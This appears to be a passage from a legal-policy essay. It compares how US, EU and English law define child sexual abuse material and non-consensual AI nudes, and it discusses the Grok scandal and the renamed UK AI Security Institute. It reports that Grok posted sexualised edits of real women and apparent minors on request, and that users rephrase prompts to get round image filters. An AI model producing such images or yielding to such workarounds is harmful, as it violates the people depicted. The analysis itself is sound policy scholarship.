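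The United Nations committee on children's rights achieved something similar without amending anything. In 2019 it asked countries to avoid the term "child pornography" where possible, but made clear that "child sexual abuse material", as it used the term, fell within the definition already in the 2000 treaty. Dąbrowska notes that the accompanying report explicitly stated that countries have a duty to criminalise the acts, whatever they call them.

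The EU's 2021 regulation, which lets messaging services look for abuse material and report it to the police, is another case of relabelling. It uses the new name throughout but defines "online child sexual abuse material" as "child pornography" and "pornographic performances" within the meaning of the 2011 directive, so the new term's meaning depends on the old ones. Dąbrowska objects that the regulation made the vocabulary less consistent, because earlier laws had treated images and performances separately and people had used CSAM only for the images.

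Dąbrowska credits the new vocabulary mainly to advice and guidelines, which could change while the treaties stayed the same. The strongest evidence is a 2024 proposal in which the European Commission explained that it had aligned its terms with standards such as the Luxembourg Guidelines. Campaigners with no power to legislate got their term into a draft law. Dąbrowska also repeats the common view that language shapes priorities and strategies, but her method, comparing legal texts, can't test that.

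### Does "abuse material" need a victim?

"Child sexual abuse material" can mean material made by abusing a child, so that each picture is a record of a crime, or material that depicts the abuse of a child, whether or not the abuse took place. This ambiguity hardly mattered while nearly all such pictures were photographs.

Campaigners have relied heavily on the first meaning. ACCCE tells journalists that every photograph or video "captures an actual situation where a child has been abused". This claim is a powerful reason to drop the word "pornography", but it is not true of a picture that software made without using any child's likeness. The argument from consent does not apply to such a picture either, because it shows no real child who could consent or refuse.

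The Foundation's 2025 article therefore needs another argument to extend the term to AI images. It argues that these images feed demand and normalise abuse even if no child was directly involved, especially when developers have trained the software on images of real children. These claims are about the images' effects, so unlike the point about consent, they need evidence.

ECPAT accepts the term "digitally generated child sexual abuse material" for images whose production involved no contact abuse of real children, but lists it among terms that need special attention. It notes that people can also make such material by hand. The longer term keeps the condemnation in "child sexual abuse material", and police and researchers can tell from it that there may be no child to find. Dropping "digitally generated" would lose that information, but calling the images "fake" might suggest that nobody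 was harmed, which is often wrong.

It is most obviously wrong when somebody uses AI to alter a picture of a real child. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* observed that most of the federal AI prosecutions its writer had seen were of this kind. The child in these cases is identifiable and has been wronged, so the argument from consent applies in full. Images that depict no real person are harder cases.

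### Imaginary children in American law

More than twenty years before AI image generators spread, American courts had to decide whether the law could treat those images like photographs of abuse. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the Seventh Circuit's opinion, traces the rulings.

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which is roughly sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious artistic, scientific or other value. But the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

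In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of child pornography even when it is not obscene. Its main reasons were that producing the material involves abusing a child, that circulating it prolongs the harm, and that sales give people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also allowed states to punish possession at home, because Ohio was trying to protect victims by destroying the market, not to control what people think.

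These are close to the campaigners' reasons for preferring "abuse material". In both, the picture is the product of a crime against a particular child. The new name therefore describes the legal basis for the American ban better than the old one did, but fits badly when no real child is involved.

In 1996 Congress kept the term "child pornography" but extended its legal definition from images of actual minors to any image, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the extension because it banned images that were not obscene and whose production had harmed no child. The Court did not consider another clause, on altered pictures of real children, which nobody had challenged, but it remarked that those images do affect real children's interests.

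Congress responded in 2003 by narrowing the 1996 wording from "appears to be" to "indistinguishable from". The 2002 ruling makes it doubtful that prosecutors could use the narrower wording against an image that is neither obscene nor based on a real child. Congress also created a separate offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, for obscene depictions of minors "of any kind". It covers computer-generated pictures, and the child need not exist.

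The second offence is called "obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children". Congress put "sexual abuse" into the name of this crime, which needs no victim, thirteen years before the Luxembourg Guidelines appeared. The offence also covers drawings. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case and described the same crime as a "child pornography offense". People have described this offence in terms of abuse, pornography and obscenity, but a prosecutor has to prove that the image is obscene.

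### The *Anderegg* ruling

The Seventh Circuit's decision of August 25, 2026 is the most important ruling so far on AI images of this kind. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man with a background in software and AI, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending some to a child. They say he made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They concede that the images do not depict any actual child and that nobody can link them to one.

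The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. All three appeal judges agreed with him. The other charges remain, so the ruling gives no protection to people who make or share such images.

The judges first asked whether *Stanley* applied. The government argued that it did not, because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material involving adults, but the court read the case as depending on where the material was, not on what it showed.

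They then asked whether the state had a reason strong enough to override the right, as it had in *Osborne*. The government gave four reasons, which are also the usual arguments for treating synthetic images like real ones.

Offenders use sexual images to persuade children to take part in sexual acts, and Congress found in 1996 that computer-made images carry the same risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the government cannot ban speech for adults merely because it might reach children. A law against sending the images to a child addresses the danger more directly, and Anderegg still faces a charge of that kind.

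**Normalisation.** People who look at these images may come to see abuse as acceptable. The Supreme Court had found only a "remote connection" between such speech and actual abuse, but left room for the government to prove a stronger one. The Seventh Circuit complained that the government had merely repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The federal sentencing commission found in 2021 that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But its 2012 report had concluded that, according to most research at the time, viewing the material does not cause sex offences without other risk factors.

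In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected as implausible the argument that a ban on synthetic images might reduce the trade in real ones. It reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing real children.

As synthetic images become indistinguishable from photographs, prosecutors may struggle to prove that a real child was involved, and police may waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court has held that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

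The technology has strengthened the fourth argument most. Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated this in 2002, when he wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images if offenders could otherwise escape prosecution. In *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026) argue that his opinion could justify such a ban. The Seventh Circuit expressed "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 ruling to modern AI, but said that only the Supreme Court could change that ruling.

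Two of the three judges raised a further argument in a separate opinion. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset that developers used to train image generators. If AI images depend on such training, demand for them might increase demand for images of real abuse, which would make the case much more like *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, and the judges thought the record was insufficient to settle it. It seems a better argument than normalisation because it involves actual victims, but a court would need evidence about the particular software, since a developer could train a model without such images.

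The name made no visible difference to the result. The court deliberately chose the term "CSAM" and called Anderegg's pictures "virtual CSAM" throughout, yet it still found that the Constitution protects possessing them at home. If the word "abuse" could persuade judges to read a ban more widely, some sign of it might have appeared here. But a binding precedent left these judges little freedom, so the ruling is weaker evidence of how the word affects courts that have a choice.

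Commentators have asked the Supreme Court to make that choice. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the present scale of AI-made material warrants reconsidering the Court's 2002 reasoning. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the Court to clarify the law.

### The European ban

EU lawmakers faced no comparable precedent. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children, as well as systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The introductory paragraphs of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) refer to "the prohibition on child sexual abuse material" and include wholly synthetic material.

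The operative clause bans AI systems that generate or manipulate anything that meets the definition in point (c) or (e) of Article 2 of Directive 2011/93. The clause uses neither "child sexual abuse material" nor "child pornography", but point (c) is the directive's definition of "child pornography", a term that also appears in the directive's title.

The definition covers more than the term "child sexual abuse material" suggests. It includes sexual depictions of real children and realistic images of a child, so it covers a convincing AI picture even if nobody abused a child to make it. It also includes depictions of any person who appears to be a child, which on its face covers an adult performer made to look younger. It is less clear whether the definition covers cartoons. One part covers any material that "visually depicts a child", but the separate mention of realistic images suggests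 that the drafters did not mean to include every drawing.

The ban is also narrower than its name because it regulates AI systems, not pictures. A company may not put a system on the market if the system is intended to make this material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The regulation exempts some lawful activity, including police work and testing whether a system complies. Merely keeping such a picture does not break the AI Act and is instead a matter for national criminal law.

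The EU is also replacing the directive. The Commission's 2024 proposal allows a direct comparison of a definition before and after its change of name:

| | 2011 directive | Commission's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Child pornography" | "Child sexual abuse material" |
| Realistic images of a child | Included | Included |
| Instructions for abusing children | Not included | Included |

The third row is a real change of scope. In *Ending child sexual abuse* (2026), Renew Europe, a party group in the European Parliament, welcomed that abuse manuals would be an explicit crime throughout the EU for the first time. The drafters had to add separate wording to cover manuals, so the new name did not produce this result. It may have made the addition easier, because written instructions are plainly "material" but would have looked odd in a definition of pornography. The drafters could also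 have created a separate offence and kept the old name.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a final version on June 22, 2026. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups, refers to it by a title that replaces "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material". The agreed version also adds crimes unrelated to the name, including designing, adapting or distributing AI systems intended to generate the material, according to Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*. The Parliament and the member states still had to adopt the deal formally when it was announced, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. The July amendment to the AI Act therefore refers to the 2011 directive, which was still in force.

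That cross-reference could widen the AI Act's ban without anyone amending the Act or changing what people call the ban. When the EU replaces a directive, it usually provides that references to the old text count as references to the new one. If it does so here, and the final definition still includes manuals, the ban could come to cover a chatbot that writes them.

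## One set of pictures under different legal definitions

The EU bans AI systems that make sexual images of children and AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. By then American and British legislators had also written laws that cover AI-made nudes, and reporters in all these places were calling the pictures deepfakes. The legal definitions still differ on nearly every element, which suggests that the everyday name did not decide the scope of the laws.

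A man copies a colleague's portrait from her employer's website and gives it to an app, which returns a convincing nude. In England he commits an offence as soon as he makes the picture. Under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act he commits an offence only if he publishes it or threatens to. The EU's AI Act puts the main burden on the company behind the app, and probably doesn't apply to him if he did it for his private amusement.

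### Four definitions and the duties attached to them

American law uses the term "digital forgery" mainly to define a crime of publishing. Someone convicted of publishing a forgery of an adult faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. Congress gave them a year to prepare, so this requirement took effect in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces it.

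Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The content doesn't have to be sexual, so a faked video of a bridge collapsing counts. A business or public body that uses AI to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial, though the makers of obvious satire or fiction may do so discreetly.

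Companies that supply the generators must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that firms with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. She refers them to the Commission's 20 July 2026 guidelines on these duties and to a code of practice.

The ban on intimate material is in a different part of the same Act and does not use the term "deep fake". It prohibits companies from supplying an AI system that makes "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also prohibits using a system for that purpose.

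In England and Wales, Parliament added the term "purported intimate image" to the Sexual Offences Act in 2025. It means an image that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, but is not, or is not only, a real photograph or film of that person. Creating one without the person's consent is an offence, and so is asking someone else to create one, even if nobody does. Sharing such an image was already a crime under the 2023 reforms, which cover computer-made images that look like photographs.

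### How real the picture has to look

The American test is whether a reasonable person could tell the forgery, "when viewed as a whole", from an authentic picture. If a forged nude showed an actress standing on the Moon, a defendant could argue that nobody would take the whole picture for a photograph, however convincing her body was.

The European Union's amending regulation rules out that argument. Under its recitals, or introductory paragraphs, the depiction of the person's face, voice or body has to be credible, "regardless of the realism of the context". The body need not match her real one either, which is important because nudification software has to make up what is under her clothes. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.

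The English wording also seems to cover the woman on the Moon, because the image only has to include what appears to be a photograph of her. It might even cover the clumsy composite that Congress left out, if the pasted face is photographic and the result still appears to show her naked.

The case is harder to decide if the man writes "AI-generated" across the bottom of the fake nude before posting it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not mention labels. His lawyer could argue that a picture "viewed as a whole" includes its caption, so no reasonable viewer would think it authentic. A prosecutor would reply that the test compares one picture with another, and that Congress can't have meant a few typed words to excuse the offence. The prosecutor's reading seems to fit a law about humiliation better, but the text allows both.

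Another American bill avoids this gap. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people who make, share or solicit such forgeries. Its definition is almost the same as the TAKE IT DOWN Act's, but it adds that a picture still counts as a forgery whatever a label or the context implies about its authenticity. A defence lawyer would have only a weak argument that this difference shows Congress left the question of labels open in the criminal law, because different sponsors wrote the two texts and a Senate vote on one bill doesn't show what Congress meant by another.

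The label causes a different problem under the EU's "deep fake" definition. Read literally, the definition excludes a video with a clear notice, because the video no longer falsely appears authentic. Its maker would then have no duty to include the notice. The sensible reading is to judge the content without the notice. On that reading, the marked nude is a deep fake, and Article 50 would require the man's notice if he were acting professionally.

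A label doesn't affect whether the ban on intimate material applies, because it shows only that the picture is false, not whether the woman agreed to it. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that being transparent about such content, or removing it after the harm is done, was "not nearly enough" (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026).

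### How much it has to show

An American prosecutor needs a picture that shows uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, an uncovered female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A faked nude of a woman seen from behind might not qualify, because the list does not include buttocks.

The EU's negotiators drew a wider boundary. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes how Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) had both proposed a ban on non-consensual sexualised deepfakes. The Commission's original proposal did not include one. A ban worded in terms of "intimate parts" could have covered only the genitals, on a strict reading, or extended to underwear, as English law does.

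The final prohibition uses the phrase "intimate parts" without defining it. The recitals list genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They introduce the list with "notably", so a court could add to it. But they exclude "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", which makes it hard to argue that an ordinary bikini picture is covered. They also exclude clothes-fitting apps if the app exposes no intimate parts or the customer has explicitly consented.

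English law has the broadest definition. A person is in an intimate state if her genitals, buttocks or breasts are exposed. They count as exposed even if they are covered only by underwear, visible through wet or transparent clothing, or hidden by something other than clothing, such as a digital blur, that covers no more than underwear would. A man who puts emojis over the nipples of a faked topless picture has therefore still made an intimate image in England, though he would have a good defence in the United States.

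Swimwear is hard to classify because a bikini covers about as much as underwear does. Read plainly, the word "underwear" doesn't include bikinis, so a faked picture of a woman standing on a beach in one may not count as intimate. But English law also covers pictures of a person doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, so her pose could make the picture intimate.

The EU's negotiators also wrote into the prohibition that a system does not "manipulate" intimate material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. The recitals give changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting the brightness as examples of such edits. Without this exception, makers of ordinary photo-editing software would need to check consent before the software sharpened a couple's private photograph.

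It also exempts some cruel edits. Someone could take a stolen nude, replace the bedroom behind the woman with her office, and write her name across the top without making the picture more explicit. The ban on AI systems would not apply, though national criminal law on sharing intimate pictures might.

The exception is harder to apply to face swaps, in which software puts one woman's face on another woman's body in an existing pornographic film. The edit adds no nudity and leaves the sexual activity the same, so a defendant could argue that the exception covers it. The stronger argument is that the software has generated a new depiction of a person who was never in the film, and the ban covers generating as well as manipulating. Face swaps were among the first pictures that people called deepfakes, so it would be odd if the ban missed them, but its drafters could have stated explicitly that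 it includes them.

### Whose picture it is, and what she agreed to

Three of the four definitions require a real and particular person. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, so a faceless nude could count if the woman's tattoo identifies her. The EU ban requires an "identifiable natural person". English law has no separate test for identifiability, but the image must purport to show another person, and that person's consent is then at issue.

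The "deep fake" definition is looser because it covers content that resembles many kinds of existing things. None of the four definitions covers a convincing nude of a woman the software invented entirely, unless she happens to resemble a real person. Legislators in all three jurisdictions have agreed on this for adults, but EU law treats imaginary children differently.

The laws require consent to different acts. US law requires her consent to publication, which the Act defines as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud or coercion. EU law requires her consent to the making of the material, and that consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The English creation offence also concerns making, but a defendant is not guilty if he reasonably believed that she consented.

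Suppose a woman lets her boyfriend make an AI nude of her for the two of them, and he posts it after they separate. Because she agreed to the picture, he has not broken the EU ban or committed the English creation offence. He has committed the English sharing offence, and may have committed the American one under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If instead he makes the picture secretly and nobody else sees it, he commits the creation offence in England but no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

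Consent does not affect whether content is a deep fake. A company that films an actor with his agreement and uses AI to translate his speech into Japanese may still have to tell viewers that it used AI.

### Intent, harm and who answers for the picture

The American crime is the only one of the four that requires either intent to harm or actual harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. A man who never meant his colleague to find the picture could still be guilty if she lost a job because of it. If the picture shows a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.

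The English creation offence requires only that he made the picture intentionally, without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consented. Like the basic sharing offence of 2023, it does not require a particular motive. A reasonable excuse is a defence.

A company can break the EU ban without wishing anyone harm, since failing to install adequate safeguards can be enough.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A photographer who sells faked nudes is therefore a deployer, but a schoolboy who makes one of a classmate probably isn't. Announcements of the ban have nonetheless said simply that nobody may use such systems in the EU.

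The EU has left people like him mostly to the criminal law of the member states. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires those states to make it a crime by June 2027 to produce and publicly share fabricated material that appears to show a person in sexually explicit activity, if it is likely to cause that person serious harm. The AI Act still allows such prosecutions, but if someone could face both a criminal prosecution and a penalty under the Act that is criminal in nature, states must respect the rule against punishing a person twice for the same conduct.

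The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not target the company that supplied the app unless it also publishes the pictures. The English offences target the person who makes or requests the picture. The British government announced in the winter of 2025–26 that it would separately ban the supply of nudification tools.

### Five items under four definitions

In the table below, the person depicted is a real adult who consented to nothing, and any other conditions, such as publication in the United States, are met. The swimwear picture is an ordinary photograph of a clothed woman that software has altered to show her standing normally in an opaque bikini. The drawing is a nude that plainly looks like a drawing.

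| Item | "Digital forgery" (US) | "Deep fake" (EU AI Act) | EU ban on intimate material | "Purported intimate image" (England and Wales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake nude | Covered: "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture | Covered: would "falsely appear" authentic | Covered: "realistic", "intimate parts" | Covered: "appears to be" a photograph |
| The same, marked "AI-generated" | Unclear: "when viewed as a whole" | Covered, and the mark serves as the disclosure | Covered: turns on "consent", not on honesty | Covered: still "appears to be, or to include" a photograph |
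| Photo altered to show swimwear | Not covered: no "uncovered" parts | Covered: no need for nudity | Not covered: "intimate parts are not revealed" | Unclear: "covered only with underwear" |
| Drawing of a recognisable person | Not covered: not "indistinguishable" | Not covered: would not "falsely appear" authentic | Not covered: not "realistic" | Not covered: does not appear to be a "photograph or film" |
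| Fake explicit audio | Not covered: not a "visual depiction" | Covered: "audio" | Covered: "audio" | Not covered: not a "photograph or film" |

"Deep fake" is the only one of the four terms that matches the popular name, and it has the widest scope and the mildest consequence. It covers the swimwear picture, which the EU's ban on intimate material doesn't, but the law only requires a professional user to add a notice. A victim who reads that the AI Act regulates deepfakes might reasonably expect more than that.

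The audio row shows how a word can decide whether a law covers a case without anyone noticing. Drafters extending laws about photographs naturally chose "image" and "visual depiction", which leave out a cloned voice that appears to describe or perform a sexual act. The EU's negotiators wrote "audio" into their ban, and the recitals mention the person's voice when they explain realism. The everyday term "nudification" would not have led them to include audio, because it refers to undressing someone.

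In England, a notice across a picture raises less doubt than swimwear does about whether the law covers it. A defendant could argue that a picture with a notice across it does not appear to be a photograph, but the English definition lacks the American wording about viewing the picture as a whole, and a nude with a notice across it still looks like a photograph.

### The Grok pictures

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a guide to the ban for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) thinks the episode probably drew more public attention than any of the small websites that had been selling such pictures for years.

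The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against social media companies, estimated that about three million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. About 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or younger.

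These counts depend heavily on how "sexualised" is defined. The Center's definition included photorealistic people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Euronews (2026) later made a much stronger claim, that Grok had generated "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images" of women and children. Neither count shows how many images were explicit. Nor does either show how many depicted a real person who had not agreed, since both included pictures that adults had edited of themselves and images of people the software had invented.

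Nobody seems to have sorted the images by which laws would apply, but the definitions allow a rough division. The bikini edits, a large share of the images, fell outside the American definition of an intimate picture and would fall outside the EU's new ban. In England, coverage would depend on whether the clothing counted as underwear, how transparent it was and what the woman appeared to be doing, so an edit that put her in lingerie would be covered, but one that put her in an ordinary swimsuit might not. A realistic edit that showed her naked would meet all four definitions.

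Many more pictures fell outside the law because the relevant rules were not yet in force. In early January 2026 the EU ban did not exist, and the AI Act's labelling duties were seven months away. The English offence of creating an intimate image had been enacted, but the government did not bring it into force until February, after the scandal. American platforms did not yet have to remove pictures within 48 hours. Prosecutors could use the American crime of publishing a forgery and the English crime of sharing one, but both were hard to apply to pictures that a user had requested and a chatbot had posted. A prosecutor would need to show that the user had himself published or shared the picture.

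European officials therefore turned to the Digital Services Act, which does not define deepfakes. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Act in January. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* pointed out that the Act covers a tool inside a platform, as Grok was, but not a separate nudification app that is neither a platform nor a search engine.

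X set a broader rule than most of the legislators did. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. A company can make or drop such a rule overnight. The rule doesn't need a definition that would hold up in court, and the women in the pictures can't enforce it.

### A "nudifier ban" that also reaches chatbots

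Most people who reported on the EU's prohibition named it after the apps. The European Commission's headline is *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), Jarovsky's heading is "Ban on AI Nudifiers", and Köver's guide calls it a *Nudifier-Verbot*. The regulation uses "nudification" only in the recitals, as a common term for the technology.

Like the ban on images of children, the text covers systems built to produce the material and systems that could foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Köver explains that general image generators and chatbots can fall into the second group, in which case the prohibition applies to the part of the system that makes the banned content.

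The recitals suggest safeguards such as removing certain pictures from the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering what it produces, and detecting abusive users. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When someone reports that users have bypassed the safeguards, the company must take reasonable steps to correct the problem.

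The word "adequate" is hard to interpret. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for pictures of a person naked or in a sexual act, but that people can get round these blocks. The regulation doesn't require perfection, but it does require companies to account for foreseeable workarounds. A company could argue that its filter is no easier to bypass than its competitors' filters. A regulator could answer that a filter that fails whenever users rephrase a request does not reliably prevent such pictures. Grok's safeguards would have been easy to judge inadequate in early January, when users got such pictures simply by asking.

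Software that anyone can download and alter is harder to regulate. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked legislators to require consent for pictures of real people and safeguards with continuous monitoring, but warned them not to endanger open-source AI through overregulation. Köver reports the group's reasoning that if developers were held responsible for every misuse by strangers, they might stop publishing their models, leaving the market to a few large corporations.

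The final text comes close to this position. The company is responsible only for output that users can get without significant technical modification, and a person who strips out the safeguards becomes responsible for the altered system. Much depends on what counts as significant. Hobbyists often adapt an image model by loading a small add-on file that someone else has trained, which takes minutes and no skill. If that is a significant modification, the original developer is not responsible for the output. If it isn't, the developer may have to do more before releasing a model that is so easy to adapt.

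A nudifier can also be lawful. The recitals allow for systems intended to make intimate pictures if their suppliers can reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent. Doctors may use systems that produce images of a patient's intimate parts, even in an emergency when the patient can't consent. Developers may build the technical capability, because the prohibition begins when they put the system on the market or into service.

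The popular name therefore leaves out chatbots and wrongly suggests that all undressing software is illegal. A European court is unlikely to use the name to narrow the ban, because the operative text does not include "nudifier" and the recitals describe the second group at length. In *Bond*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a broad definition. The name is more likely to mislead makers of general photo tools, who may read the headlines and assume that the ban does not cover them.

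The history also suggests that the name did not set the scope. Members of the Parliament had started the campaign for a ban, and Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people perceived a "lacuna in the law" that the revision of the AI Act gave them an opportunity to fill. Reporters were already calling the apps "nudifiers". Then the largest scandal involved Grok, a general chatbot, and the final text covered general chatbots while the name stayed the same. The Grok scandal explains that coverage better than the name does, though legislators might have thought of chatbots anyway.

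### Enforcement and supply

The ban had been in force for three days by 5 December 2026, so the evidence so far is about preparations for it. EUbusiness reports that the Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. The Act does not apply to the apps directly, but it does apply to the app stores and search engines where people find them.

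The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which supplement its existing guidelines on the other practices that the AI Act forbids. It invited comments until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, companies have to judge for themselves what "reasonable and adequate" means, relying mainly on the recitals. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

National authorities will do much of the enforcement. In Germany, the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is responsible, and according to Köver it has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act duties. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. It also supervises AI embedded in very large platforms. The AI Office would therefore handle a case like Grok's, while a national regulator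 would handle a small app built on another developer's model. Victims can complain to the authorities and also go to court themselves.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000. It might expect to earn more than that by continuing, so an order to withdraw the product, or its removal from app stores, could be the more serious threat.

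These measures are meant to reduce a large supply. Euronews reported that deepfake pornography apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times worldwide as of 2026, and that downloads rose 118% in 2024. The download total is a crude measure because it includes one-time and repeat installs and excludes people who used a website or ran a model at home.

Earlier measures give little reason to expect a quick fall. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 in November 2025, but the offence was failing to check visitors' ages. In the spring of 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for such material, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the sections for AI-made intimate pictures on three other forums with the sections for other kinds of pornography, and found that people requested and shared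 more of the AI-made pictures there.

That comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the site's closure, since the two came within days of each other and the duty to remove pictures had not yet begun. The result is consistent with users of the closed site moving elsewhere. The EU ban targets the tools, not the places where people post the results, so it could work differently. App stores can delist a product across a whole continent at once, but downloaded models will stay on the computers of people who already have them.

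## "Safety", "security", "discrimination" and "catastrophic risk" as limits on what is regulated

Governments use broad names such as "safety" and "catastrophic risk" in the titles of institutes and the definitions in statutes, whereas "revenge porn" and "deepfake" each name a particular kind of act. A broad name can determine whether anyone has the job of looking for a harm. Staff at an institute for AI security have little reason to study a biased hiring program, and a company whose legal duties concern catastrophes may not have to report an incident that kills one person.

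### The British and American institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most serious dangers, The Independent reported when a later government renamed the institute.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The press release also quotes Kyle as saying that the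 institute's work "won't change".

Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been working on bias. Ten days later Kyle took roughly that position. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he says the team had "always focussed on" security and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Kyle (2025) gave the chair of the House of Commons science committee the same reason for the new name. His account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. The Independent also reported that the remit still covered AI's wider effects on society at the time of the change, so the government did drop something from the institute's formal remit.

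It is less clear how much research the government dropped. In July 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the renamed institute, published an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults on how far chatbots can shift political opinions. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Misinformation was one of the two social harms Sunak had mentioned, so at least some work on those harms continued, although the researchers may well have started it before the name changed. Publications are a better guide here than budget totals, because an institute can move money from one harm to another without changing its total budget.

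The government also gave the institute new work. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, partly to find ways of stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. "Security" still covered more than deliberate misuse. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

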